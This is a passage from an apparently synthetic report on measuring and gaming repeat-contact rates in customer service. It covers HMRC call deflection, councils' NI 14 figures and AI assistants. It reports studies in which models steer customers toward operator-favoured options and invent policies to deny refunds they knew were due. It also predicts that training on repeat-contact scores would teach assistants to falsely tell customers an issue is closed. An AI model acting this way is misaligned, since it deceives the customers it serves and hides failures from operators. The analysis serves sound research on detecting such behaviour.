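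Some people stay quiet because they depend on the organisation that failed them and fear how it would treat them if they complained. Healthwatch Coventry's *NHS complaints system lets people down, new research warns* (2025) reports that 20% of respondents were scared that complaining would affect their treatment. A carer told PHSO, the health ombudsman, that staff on a ward would say "that's the one who complains over there in the corner". People are unlikely to have this fear about a shop's chatbot, but a benefits claimant might well hesitate to challenge an AI assistant run by the office that pays them.

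Customers made vulnerable by their health, finances or recent misfortunes appear to have more failures to report but to tell companies less. According to MPA's *Many vulnerable customers do not get needed support*, which covers research by the FCA, 44% of them had a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of other customers. Only four in ten had told their provider about their circumstances. Operators therefore have good reason to measure abandonment separately for vulnerable customers, because an average across all customers could hide a higher rate among them. The research did not follow individual problems to their end, so it doesn't prove that vulnerable customers abandon more problems.

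### Finding failures that nobody reports

An operator can look for silent failures by surveying users, having experts check conversations, or tracing what happened to each request. Each method misses some failures that another can find.

| Route to silence | Follow-up survey | Expert audit | Outcome record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a wrong answer | Usually misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the error has a recorded result |
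| Giving up | Finds it | Finds most cases | Finds it if the request stays open |
| Switching provider | Finds it if former customers are included | Finds the bad answer, not the departure | Shows the closed account, not the reason |
| Going to another body | Finds it if asked about | Finds the bad answer, not the later visit | Needs the other body's records |

A follow-up survey should sample randomly from everyone who tried to use the service, including those who never got through, and ask people with an unsolved problem what they did next. Their answers give a direct estimate of $r$ for failures that people know about. Few people answer such surveys, so the operator should also phone a small random sample of those who did not reply to learn whether they fared worse.

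A survey's result can depend on who is asked. In the United States, 87% of Social Security callers who answered a post-call survey said their first contact had resolved the issue, according to Fox News. The survey covered only callers who had reached an employee, which excluded people who had used only automated services and people who hung up while waiting. Moore, writing for the Senior Citizens League, a pensioners' group, reports that callers abandoned 911,000 calls in September 2025, down from 3.4 million that January. Some of those callers will have rung back and got help, but the survey did not measure how many.

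HMRC's *Individuals Customer Experience and Perceptions Survey 2025 technical report* describes a better starting point, a survey of the general public aged 16 or over, which can include people who never rang. HMRC reported that in the 2024 survey, 21% of individuals said there had been an error in their tax affairs in the past year, and 53% of those blamed HMRC. So about 11% of individuals thought HMRC had made a mistake, whether or not they had contacted anyone about it. The true figure could be higher, because people can report only the errors they have discovered.

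Expert audits can find errors that users believed. Hwang and colleagues' method is a good model because at least two judges reviewed each session and could follow it from beginning to end. They also sampled more of the difficult sessions, which is efficient as long as the operator weights the results before reporting an overall rate. For a service assistant, the auditor needs the company's rules and the customer's records as well as the chat, or they will miss errors like Air Canada's.

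The auditor also needs to check whether the task was completed, because satisfaction ratings can miss failures. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated how satisfied the customer would be in 150 simulated service conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed to complete the task, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. The raters agreed well with each other, but their ratings didn't indicate whether the customer had got the refund or the booking. One conversation that stopped in the middle of the task was among the better rated.

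In such cases, an outcome record shows whether the refund arrived or the booking exists. The operator can list every request that should have led to an action and, after the promised date, check which ones did not. This check needs no reply from the customer and can cover every request, but it works only when meeting the need produces something the operator records. If a customer wanted to understand a bill, there may be nothing to check.

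Customers' representatives can sometimes keep such a record when the operator doesn't. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, and CIOT had tax advisers log their dealings with HMRC for six weeks. Even when the advisers got through, they fully resolved only 34% of their queries. HMRC had been reporting that it settled about 80% of contacts at the first attempt. The figures cover different people and contacts, since advisers tend to call about harder cases and HMRC's figure includes simple online tasks. But the advisers knew whether each client's problem was resolved, and they would have recorded a failure even if they never called again.

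## When is the assistant itself the cause of a repeat contact?

An operator that has found a failure still has to find its cause. Seddon attributes failure demand to the way the organisation designs and manages its work. He argues that only predictable failure demand is preventable, and that anything predictable must result from the current design. One of his examples is a council that handles housing benefit and council tax separately. Benefits staff tell a claimant that the tax bill will change, but the council keeps chasing the old amount, so the claimant rings to ask why. Answering that call well does not stop the next claimant from ringing for the same reason.

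Rules for staff can have the same effect. Seddon says call handlers who must keep calls to a set time often close a problem instead of solving it, so it comes back. Alibaba may have created a similar problem when it tested its autonomous agent. Wang and colleagues report that workers' pay for most chats depended partly on quality, but pay for the kind of chat the agent could take depended on volume. Workers therefore had less financial reason to step in when one of the agent's chats was going badly.

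Under Seddon's argument, workers are not to blame for a system they did not design. This does not excuse an AI assistant's errors, because the assistant is part of the design. The operator chose it, wrote its instructions and decided which records it can read. If it gives everyone the wrong refund deadline, the operator can predict the resulting calls and prevent them by correcting the assistant. The operator can also predict roughly how many customers occasional errors will affect, though not which ones. A model that misstates the deadline in 3% of chats will mislead about 30 customers in every 1,000.

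The assistant is probably not the only cause of repeat contacts. They were already common on Taobao when people handled nearly all the chats, and T-Tech's new assistant cut repeat contacts within 48 hours by only about 15%. Some of the remaining contacts came from the assistant's mistakes, but others presumably came from the referral programme's rules or the wait for a bonus.

### One late refund, five causes

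Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots to an online shop that promises refunds within ten days. On day 12 she asks the shop's assistant where her money is, and on day 16 she asks again. The log would record the same repeat contact whether or not the assistant caused it.

| Cause | What happened on day 12 | What would have prevented the repeat | Misaligned with the customer? | Misaligned with the shop? |
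|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The assistant said the money was on its way, but the payment had failed | A correct answer and a new payment | Yes | Yes |
| Misread need | It explained how to send boots back | A question about what she wanted | Yes | Yes |
| No authority or data | It could not see or reissue the failed payment | Access to payments, or a handover to staff | Only if it hid this or offered no handover | Depends on its instructions |
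| Slow process | It correctly said the warehouse was three weeks behind | A faster warehouse | No | No |
| Operator's instruction | It pressed her to take a voucher instead | A different instruction | Yes | No |

A fair standard for judging misalignment is the best the assistant could have done with the information and powers it had. Counting every gap between what the customer needed and what she got would include all five cases, even the slow warehouse, which a perfect assistant could not have fixed. In that case the assistant met the standard, and the shop failed her. When the assistant could not reissue the payment, it met the standard if it admitted this and passed her to someone who could.

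An assistant that lacks data can give a wrong answer by guessing. While building T-Tech's assistant, Stoianov and colleagues checked whether the documents and records it would have supported 8,680 factual claims that human staff had made to customers. About 2,190 claims lacked full support. Roughly half of these concerned the individual customer's records, such as which bonus was due. About a quarter concerned general rules missing from the assistant's documents, and the rest concerned procedure, such as whether staff could reconsider a decision. An assistant trained to imitate the staff would learn to make such claims without being able to check them. The assistant is at fault for guessing, even though the operator is responsible for the missing record.

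A repeat contact also looks the same whether the assistant misunderstood a request or had no means of carrying it out. A checklist in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) usefully separates these failures, which need different repairs. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of "I need to change my trip", which can trigger the wrong policy when the assistant should have asked a question. Giving that assistant more powers would not help and might let it change the wrong booking.

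### When the operator wants something else

Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, blames companies more than their chatbots, arguing that AI does what it is told. The article cites a survey by Qualtrics, which sells customer research software. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI in general. Companies' priorities may partly explain the difference, but so may customers' lack of choice, since people open ChatGPT when they expect it to help, while a company can send every customer to a chatbot.

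Controlled tests give better evidence of how far assistants follow an operator's wishes. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise on everyday choices between two options. They recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

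The nine open-source models steered customers towards the operator's choice in 13.9% of replies without an instruction and 54.1% with one. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 2.1%, whatever the instruction. Since models do not always follow the operator's instructions, a developer whose model will press a poor customer to give up $270 shares the blame with the operator that asked for it.

Outsiders would struggle to prove that an operator had given such an instruction. When the assistant was told to hide its goal, software given only the conversation scored 53% at detecting whether the operator was behind a sales push, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training the software on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. An operator can investigate its own assistant more easily, as long as it has kept a dated copy of the instructions.

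An assistant may also deny a refund without being told to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that separates this from an ordinary mistake. A model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to their card. If it answers correctly, it is given a private business goal that favours refusing but does not mention lying, and it then deals with a simulated customer.

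Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several of the eight kinds of service. Inventing a policy was the most common method in five of the eight. Most models lied substantially more when explicitly told to deny what was due.

An operator could apply this method to a real repeat contact by giving the model the same records and question several times without the business goal. If the answer is now that the refund is due, the goal probably caused the denial. If the answer is still no, the fault is more likely to lie in the model or its information, or the denial may have been right. For example, if the boots came back muddy and the shop does not refund worn goods, an assistant that honestly refuses has done its job, even if the customer writes three more times.

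### Good answers that hide a slow process

A slow process is the easiest of the five causes to overlook, because an assistant can answer the resulting questions cheaply. Suppose delays in the shop's warehouse lead 5,000 customers a month to ask about late refunds. If staff answer at £4 a time, the questions cost £20,000 a month, and a £60,000 repair to the warehouse's systems that ended the delays would pay for itself in three months. If an assistant answers them for 20p each, they cost £1,000 a month, and the repair takes five years to pay for itself. Customers wait equally long for their money in both cases, but the shop has much less financial reason to fix the delays when the assistant answers.

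The repeat rate may improve as well. A customer who is accurately told to expect the money in two weeks has no reason to ask again within seven days, if that is the period over which repeats are counted. The answer helps the customer, who no longer has to check every day while the shop fixes the problem at the warehouse. But a manager who sees few repeats, few handovers and good ratings may not realise that anything needs fixing.

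To keep the fault visible, the shop can count every question about a late refund, including those the assistant answered correctly the first time. It should count questions that follow customers' own mistakes separately, which HMRC could not do. It could also charge each late-refund question to the warehouse's budget at the old £4, so that the charge does not fall just because answering has become cheaper. The assistant makes the counting easier because it can record the reason for each contact, which Seddon's team had to learn by listening.

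### Why staff look worse when AI takes the easy cases

Difficult cases fail more often, whoever handles them. *Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (Pi, Yang and Liu, 2024) scored the difficulty of 450,000 written chats between Amazon's customers and its staff. A chat scored highly if the staff member wrote many sentences and the issue was hard for a trained program to classify. The researchers read 200 chats from the top 5% and 200 from the bottom 5%. Staff had resolved 26% of the high-complexity chats and 85% of the low-complexity ones. Staff had transferred 62% of the high-complexity chats at least once, compared with 11% of the low-complexity ones.

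These figures probably exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Pi and colleagues calculated the score from the finished chat and gave its length double weight, so a simple problem that an employee handled badly could count as complex. They also counted a chat as unresolved if it led to a follow-up call, even if that call was the proper next step. They acknowledge that complexity may not be the only reason for the gap. They did not measure repeat contacts, although unresolved problems are likely to lead to more of them.

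An operator that gives its easy cases to AI leaves its staff with a harder mix, as happened at HMRC when simple questions moved online. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 new problems a month, 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard. It gives 6,000 of the easy ones to an assistant, which handles them slightly worse than staff did.

| | New problems | Easy ones that lead to a repeat | Hard ones that lead to a repeat | Overall repeat rate |
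|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Staff after | 4,000 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Assistant | 6,000 | 12% | None handled | 12% |

The assistant leads to 120 more repeats a month than staff would have had with the same problems, but a manager who compared its 12% repeat rate with the staff's 30% would think it far better than the staff and give it more work. The staff's repeat rate has risen by two-thirds, although they serve each kind of customer as well as before. Their average call also gets longer, rising from seven minutes to ten if an easy call takes five minutes and a hard one takes 15.

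Staff might also get worse. People who spend all day on hard cases may tire or leave, and new recruits no longer get the easy calls they used to learn from. Overall averages can't separate this decline from a change in the mix of cases.

### Tracing failures to a cause

Recent studies of AI agents in use point to different main causes of failure, partly because they used different evidence. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examined 1,196 failures described on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to a mixture. The same symptom could have either source. For example, a request to an outside service might fail because the agent had made up a detail or because the service was down.

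*PRISM* (2026), which draws on 35 business agents, attributes most setbacks in live use to agents not following the prescribed procedure. An agent might skip an identity check, or ask why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether they can. These agents had the right information, so adding more documents would not have helped.

Neither study shows how often a customer service assistant causes repeat contacts. Programmers readily report broken connections, but they may never learn that an assistant politely answered the wrong question. Li and colleagues also looked for the main source of each failure, which may be why they found so few with mixed sources. Two people agreed fairly well on the source of each failure in a sample of 150 (kappa = 0.71).

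Mixed causes are probably common in customer service. For example, a refund may be late and the assistant may also be wrong about it. *SkillForge* (2026), a paper on technical support for cloud computing, describes a method that suits such cases better. It checks each bad case separately for faults in style, knowledge, tool use and the questions the assistant asked, so it can record several faults in one case.

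### Isolating the assistant's effect

The most reliable way to learn how many repeat contacts an assistant causes is to assign customers at random to the assistant or the existing service, as T-Tech did. With enough customers, both groups have a similar mix of easy and hard problems and face the same slow refunds, so any difference in their repeat rates is due to the assistant or to chance. Alibaba randomised workers instead. If an operator randomised individual chats, a customer whom the assistant failed on Monday might get a person on Wednesday, and it would be harder to tell which of them caused a third contact on Friday.

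Suppose 33% of customers return in the assistant's group and 30% in the staff's. The assistant has added a net three repeats per 100 customers, but it might have caused eight and prevented five. The comparison also can't show whether a 30% repeat rate is acceptable. If every refund is three weeks late, the delay affects both groups equally and doesn't change the difference between them.

A test of a whole assistant also doesn't show which part of it made the difference. T-Tech's new assistant had new documents and tools as well as a new model. Usage figures can sometimes limit how much of the difference one part could explain. The assistant used one new tool, for finding missing applications, in only 2% of conversations, so that tool could explain at most two points of the 17.5-point rise in conversations closed without staff.

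To isolate the model's effect, an operator has to change only the model. T-Tech came close in an earlier nine-day trial, which included two assistants built from the same base model but trained differently. Assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the conversations they reviewed from one assistant and 0.9% of those from the other.

An operator that cannot randomise can compare the assistant's repeat rate with that of staff within one type of issue. The bank would then have seen that its assistant did worse than staff on easy problems. But a type such as "late refund" covers both forgotten payments and disputed ones, and if staff get most of the disputes, the comparison will still favour the assistant. The operator should also assign the type before anyone replies. Amazon's staff choose an issue code after the chat, when their choice may reflect how it went. In Alibaba's trial, chats in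 both groups carried a label for whether the agent could take them, so Wang and colleagues could compare chats with the same label.

In a staggered rollout, the operator introduces the assistant in one region at a time. Suppose the repeat rate rises from 20% to 24% in the north after the assistant arrives, and from 20% to 22% in the south, which does not have it yet. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or two percentage points. This method controls for anything that affects both regions equally, such as a postal strike. The estimate is wrong if a northern warehouse closed that month, or if the operator started in the north because service there was already getting worse. Using many regions and choosing their start dates at random reduces these problems.

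These comparisons don't show why a particular customer came back. To find out, someone has to take a random sample of repeat contacts, read each one alongside the earlier contact, and check the customer's records, the progress of the refund and the assistant's instructions at the time. If the assistant contributed to 60 repeats in a sample of 200, it contributed to an estimated 30% of all repeats, with a margin of error of about six points. The reviewer still has to guess whether each customer would have come back without the assistant's contribution. A customer who got the wrong date for a refund might have returned anyway if the refund was also three weeks late.

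Software can suggest causes, but people need to check them. In a test on 100 examples, the program T-Tech used to look for missing information found 90% of the gaps, but about a third of its flags were false alarms.

The operator can also test some causes by replaying the conversation with one thing changed. T-Tech did this to find out whether poor document search was causing its assistant's mistakes. It replaced the search results in 207 past conversations with the correct information. The share of answers with an unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking statement went from 8.3% to 8.2%, so a better search tool would hardly have reduced those errors.

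## What happens when a low repeat-contact rate becomes the goal?

An operator that knows why its customers come back can remove some of the causes. It can also lower its repeat-contact rate without removing any, by making contact harder or recording contacts differently. British councils had the chance to do both from 2008, when the government began collecting a figure for avoidable contact.

### National Indicator 14

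The figure was National Indicator 14 (NI 14), the percentage of a council's customer contacts that it could have avoided. The idea followed a 2006 report by Sir David Varney, which described the time people wasted giving the same information to several public bodies, and the time each body wasted processing it separately. According to Public Finance's *Varney calls for more citizen-friendly services* (2008), a Service Transformation Agreement of October 2007 then required the public sector to reduce unnecessary contacts. NI 14 was to be one of the agreement's two key measures of progress.

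Varney also thought services compared themselves with each other too little. He told Public Finance that 60% of contact centres did not yet benchmark their performance, which he found "disappointing". A common measure could help. If one council's benefits office could have avoided 40% of its contacts and a neighbouring council's, with the same rules, only 20%, the first would have a good reason to visit the second.

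The comparison works only if both councils count the same things, and the definition made that unlikely. Seddon says that officials renamed his term, failure demand, as "avoidable contact" and defined it through examples. He expected unproductive arguments about which contacts fitted. Even the official data record, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *NI 014*, describes two different measures. Its title refers to the share of contact that is "of low or no value to the customer", but its summary compares the number of contacts with the number of resolved requests. If a council needs 1,300 contacts to resolve 1,000 requests, and the extra 300 are all avoidable, the first measure gives 23% and the second 130%.

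*NI 14 indicator fails to follow Varney advice on role of web* (2008), the response to the government's consultation by Socitm, a society of IT managers, proposed a third version, in which councils would also count every call or visit about something that people could have done on the website. Socitm had a financial reason, as it quoted figures showing that a phone transaction cost 24 times as much as one on the web. It also accepted that people might avoid a website because it was hard to use. But under its definition, a council would have recorded an avoidable contact when it solved a tenant's problem in one phone call, and nothing when a tenant gave up on the website.

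Few councils could classify every contact, so the guidance included detailed advice on sample sizes. Socitm warned that sampling would add so much interpretation that the results would be poor for benchmarking, and that many councils would not submit a figure. Seddon thought the advice missed the point, because managers need to know which failures recur predictably, and they can't learn that from a precise percentage. He is right about what managers need, but a council that wants to know whether its overall percentage has changed still needs a large sample. If it samples 400 contacts a year, a rise from 30% to 33% could easily be due to chance.

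### What councils did with the figure

Copeland, a council in Cumbria, reported those two scores, 30% and then 33%. In June 2010 its customer services manager told councillors in *NI 14* (Fawcett, 2010) that the way staff recorded the data was time-consuming and inaccurate. The results were also too vague to use. The benefits service had a rate of 40%, and staff had filed most of those contacts under "clarification required". That could mean that a letter was confusing, that claimants didn't know what happened next, or that they didn't know how to claim, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

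By then the government had dropped NI 14. Fawcett still asked for £9,000 to improve the recording system, so that staff could choose specific reasons such as "customer did not understand letter". He wrote that the indicator's purpose had never been the percentage itself. Copeland's managers wanted more detailed data just when they no longer had to report it, which suggests that the national requirement had not given the council what it needed. That October the local government minister, Eric Pickles, scrapped the remaining national indicators too, saying that councils could better spend the money on helping elderly people stay in their homes.

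Seddon had already found councils trying to look good. One county council reported 15% failure demand, and he concluded after a quick look that its managers were counting failure demand as value demand. Suppose 400 of 1,000 contacts are failure demand, and 250 of those are people asking what has happened to an application. If staff record those 250 as value demand because they were able to answer them, the reported rate falls from 40% to 15%.

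Seddon does not name the council or publish its data. He believes that up to 90% of contacts with councils are avoidable, so he was always likely to find a figure of 15% suspicious. Copeland's experience also shows that poor records can give a council an unreliable figure without anyone trying to cheat.

In his other example, which is harder to explain innocently, some managers told their staff to tell customers not to call back. This advice can help if it comes with a promise that the council keeps, such as to send a text message by Friday. Otherwise, it only discourages people whose problem may still be unsolved from calling, and the council's score improves anyway.

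Other targets can also create failure demand. Seddon argues that councils with eight weeks to decide a planning application meet the deadline by refusing more applications, attaching more conditions or asking applicants to withdraw, and that these applicants come back later.

### HMRC's deflected calls

In the first 11 months of 2023-24, about a third of calls to HMRC ended after a deflection message, a recording that steers callers towards another service, usually online. The share had been about a quarter for the previous five years. According to the National Audit Office, callers could at first ignore the message and stay on the line for an adviser. HMRC then began ending some calls if it believed the caller could settle the matter online.

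The table shows what happened to HMRC's calls that year, scaled up from 11 months to 12.

| Outcome | Calls (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ended after a deflection message | 12.3 |
| Ended after a "busy" message | 3.0 |
| Caller hung up in the queue | 4.9 |
| Answered by an adviser | 16.3 |

The 12.3 million include both callers who chose to leave after hearing the advice and callers whom HMRC cut off, and the published figures don't separate them. HMRC also did not know how many in either group solved their problem online, because it could not follow a person from the phone to the website. Of callers who heard a deflection message, 28% were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. HMRC had expected a low score. A recording may annoy people who wanted to speak to someone, even if the website then gives them what they need.

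Some of HMRC's callers had probably tried the website already, so a recording that sent them back to it would have been useless to them. In a 2022 survey of people who had dealt with HMRC both by phone and online, 69% said they had phoned because they could not resolve the issue online.

HMRC had a reasonable argument for restricting calls. In 2023 it closed its Self Assessment helpline for three months, which freed 350 staff. It hoped that moving staff to its backlog of letters would reduce the number of people ringing to chase a reply, which would have been a real cut in failure demand. HMRC considered the closure a success that had not harmed tax returns or payments. But it had not estimated the effect on customers in its plans, and more people asked some tax advice organisations for help. In March 2024 HMRC announced further restrictions, then withdrew them a day later after criticism.

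### A better score from fewer callers

HMRC's main measure of its phone service is the share of attempts to reach an adviser that succeed. The National Audit Office puts this at 67% for 2023-24, although advisers answered only 45% of all calls. The first figure is higher because it leaves out calls deflected by recorded messages. Advisers answered 16.3 million of the 24.2 million calls that got past those messages.

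Deflecting more people can therefore raise the success rate even if advisers answer no more calls. If HMRC had deflected only a quarter of its calls, as it did the year before, about 3.2 million more callers would have joined the queue. With the same number answered, the success rate would have been about 59%. HMRC expected its reported phone performance to improve when it stopped serving some taxpayers by phone, since fewer people would be trying to get through. The auditors do not suggest that HMRC restricted calls to improve the figure, and its staff shortage is enough to explain the restrictions.

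The same thing could happen to HMRC's return-window measure, the share of online users who do not phone within seven days. If people learn that nobody will answer, fewer will phone, and the online service will seem to have met more of their needs.

### Parliament's criticism and HMRC's reply

In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, said HMRC had been "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of forcing people online, and had restricted phone access before its digital services were ready. Civil Service World reported that Jim Harra, who ran HMRC, called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said the department would always answer the phone to those who needed extra help. The committee's chair then defended its "right to raise concerns" (Markson, 2025, *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC's customer service approach*).

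HMRC cut its average wait from about 28 minutes in March 2024 to 11 minutes in October, with an extra £51 million and about 1,500 more staff. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Harra also said that frozen tax thresholds had brought roughly three million more people into the income tax system in a couple of years. Many of them had never dealt with HMRC before. A pensioner who gets a first tax bill, for example, may well ring to ask what it is.

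This recovery doesn't rebut the committee's main charge, which was about the period before the money arrived. The National Audit Office had found that HMRC couldn't keep up with its calls and letters, and saw closing phone lines as the only way to clear the backlog and push people online. So HMRC did restrict calls as a matter of policy, but the evidence does not show that it wanted people to have a bad experience. The committee didn't make this distinction clear when it used the word "deliberately" to describe the poor service.

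HMRC had also been cutting off anyone who waited 70 minutes. It did this to 43,690 callers in 11 months, up from 6,875 in the whole of the previous year. HMRC did not warn them or call them back, according to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*. Dunton (2025) reports in *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* that HMRC later agreed to give accurate estimates of waiting times, warn people before cutting them off and offer callbacks, all through a new phone system due in 2026-27.

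HMRC refused to bring back a target for waiting times. It preferred to keep the share of attempts that succeed because this gave a "more rounded" picture that included people who gave up in the queue. That is an advantage over average waiting time, which covers only the callers who got through. But neither measure includes the 12.3 million deflected calls.

### Hiding the route to staff

An operator can deflect people less noticeably with an AI assistant than with a recording. It can remove the phone number from its website, instruct the assistant to offer a person only after three failed answers, or have the assistant answer every request for staff with another question. PayPal's assistant kept offering Pollick a person who never came, and she could not have known whether this was a fault or a policy.

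Barriers lower the repeat rate only if people give up or go somewhere the operator doesn't count, and they can also raise it. Many HMRC customers rang more than once before getting through, and a customer who can't find the button to reach staff may reword the same question five times. A manager who hides the button might see repeats rise for a few weeks, then mistake the later fall for an improvement in the assistant when customers have just learned that trying again is pointless.

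Some barriers are defensible. A bank that asks customers what they need before connecting them can send a fraud victim to the right team. The customer answers one question and avoids a transfer. At HMRC, 9% of calls in 2023-24 had gone to the wrong team. The barrier becomes harmful when customers who have answered the question, or who cannot answer it, still cannot get through.

### Training an assistant to sound final

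An operator could also train the assistant to reduce repeat contacts. The operator would label each past chat by whether the customer made contact again within seven days, train a second model to predict that label from the assistant's answers, and then adjust the assistant to give answers that the second model predicts are unlikely to be followed by another contact.

A customer whose energy company has charged her twice might ask its AI assistant for help. The assistant could say that the second charge looks like a mistake, that it cannot reverse the charge, and that she should ring the billing team. That answer is honest and useful, but it leads straight to another contact. The assistant could instead say that her account is up to date and she need do nothing more, which she may believe until her next statement arrives three weeks later. If answers are scored by whether the customer makes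 contact again within seven days, training would favour the second answer. This could happen without the model intending to mislead her, because training makes high-scoring answers more common.

The same training could also make an assistant better. Customers are less likely to return if an answer covers their next question, for example by telling them when a refund will arrive and what to do if it doesn't. Whether the model learns to give complete answers or ones that only sound final depends on which are easier for it to produce, and on whether the label captures customers the model has misled.

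Training on users' reactions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Chai trained its chatbots towards replies that kept people talking, and more people came back. When an OpenAI model flattered users, the company partly blamed a score based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But neither company was trying to reduce follow-up questions, and Chai wanted more of them. These cases therefore support only the general point that a model can move towards whatever its developer rewards, with side effects the developer did not want.

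Some models also invented policies to avoid giving refunds when researchers gave them a private business goal. Those models were following a goal in their instructions rather than a habit learned in training. The closest example of the habit itself is the council staff whose managers had them tell customers not to call back. The idea that an assistant will learn to sound final is still a prediction, but a developer could test it cheaply. It could train two copies of one model, rewarding one when customers don't make contact again and the other when a reviewer confirms that the problem was solved. It could then compare how often each copy wrongly tells customers that a matter is closed.

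### A right to reach a person

New York City's proposed rule of October 2026 would make some of these tactics harder. Businesses would have to let customers talk to a person, so they could not remove the route to staff. The rule would also fix the window for counting returning customers at 72 hours, so a business could not shorten it to lower its repeat-contact rate.

An assistant could still delay contact until after the 72-hour window. If it told every customer to wait five working days, few would return in time to be counted, whether or not anything happened on the fifth day. Because the count includes returns about new problems, a business with loyal customers might also have a higher count than one whose customers leave. The count is therefore unsuitable for ranking businesses. If the city fined businesses with high counts, they would have a reason to discourage contact. The city could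 more safely use the records to choose which businesses to inspect.

HMRC's experience shows why the wording of a right to speak to a person matters. Its callers could ask for an adviser, but tens of thousands waited 70 minutes before the line went dead. A rule that requires only an offer of human help would permit this. A stronger rule would set a maximum wait or guarantee a callback, and require that the person who answers can correct the problem.

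An automatic trigger could help enforce such a standard. The MPs wanted HMRC to take corrective action, perhaps with extra staff, whenever service fell more than five percentage points below target. According to Dunton, HMRC declined because it already adjusted staffing continuously. But it had missed its phone target for years while doing so, which is a good argument for a trigger.

### Using the count without rewarding it

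The National Audit Office and Seddon disagree about whether an organisation should have a target for failure demand. The auditors recommended that HMRC set an annual target for reducing it. HMRC had been estimating its failure demand for years, but without a target nobody had to reduce it. Seddon, who prefers occasional snapshots, thinks such targets are self-defeating because managers will try to lower the number rather than improve the service.

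An operator can address much of both concerns by making managers responsible for particular causes. Suppose a confusing letter leads to 4,000 contacts a month. The manager rewrites the letter, and the operator counts the contacts about it to see whether the new version works. This requires the kind of detailed reasons for contact that Copeland wanted to record. The overall rate can still show where to look, but it should not determine a manager's bonus, a supplier's fee or the score used to train a model.

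The repeat-contact rate needs other measures alongside it, even when no one is rewarded for lowering it. In the invented example below, a bank's rate falls from 20% to 15% in two different ways.

| | Before | Assistant makes fewer errors | Bank hides the route to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Issues solved in the end, according to an audit | 75% | 82% | 71% |
| Requests for a person that never reach one | 5% | 5% | 40% |

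The repeat rate is the same in the last two columns, but the audit and the unmet requests show which change helped customers. A bank could manipulate these measures too, by leaving deflected customers out of its abandonment figure, much as HMRC's success rate leaves out deflected callers, or by letting the team that runs the assistant choose which chats to audit. The figures should cover everyone who tried to make contact, and someone outside the team should draw the audit sample.

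Each way of lowering the count also leaves evidence somewhere else.

| Way of lowering the count | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Recording failures as ordinary enquiries | Have outsiders reclassify a random sample |
| Telling customers not to come back | Search the chats for such advice, then check whether the problem was solved |
| Promising a result just after the return window | Check the outcome on the promised date |
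| Hiding the route to staff | Show the route clearly to a random group of customers |

The last of these checks is the most direct way to find out which contacts a barrier prevents. The bank could give one customer in 20 a prominent button for reaching staff and leave everyone else with the usual screen. If 22% of the first group contact the bank again and only 15% of the rest do, the seven-point difference represents contacts that the usual screen prevents. Some customers will use the button just because they prefer talking to a person, so staff would need to read a sample of the contacts made with it. If most involve an unsolved problem, the bank should show everyone the button, even though its repeat rate will rise.
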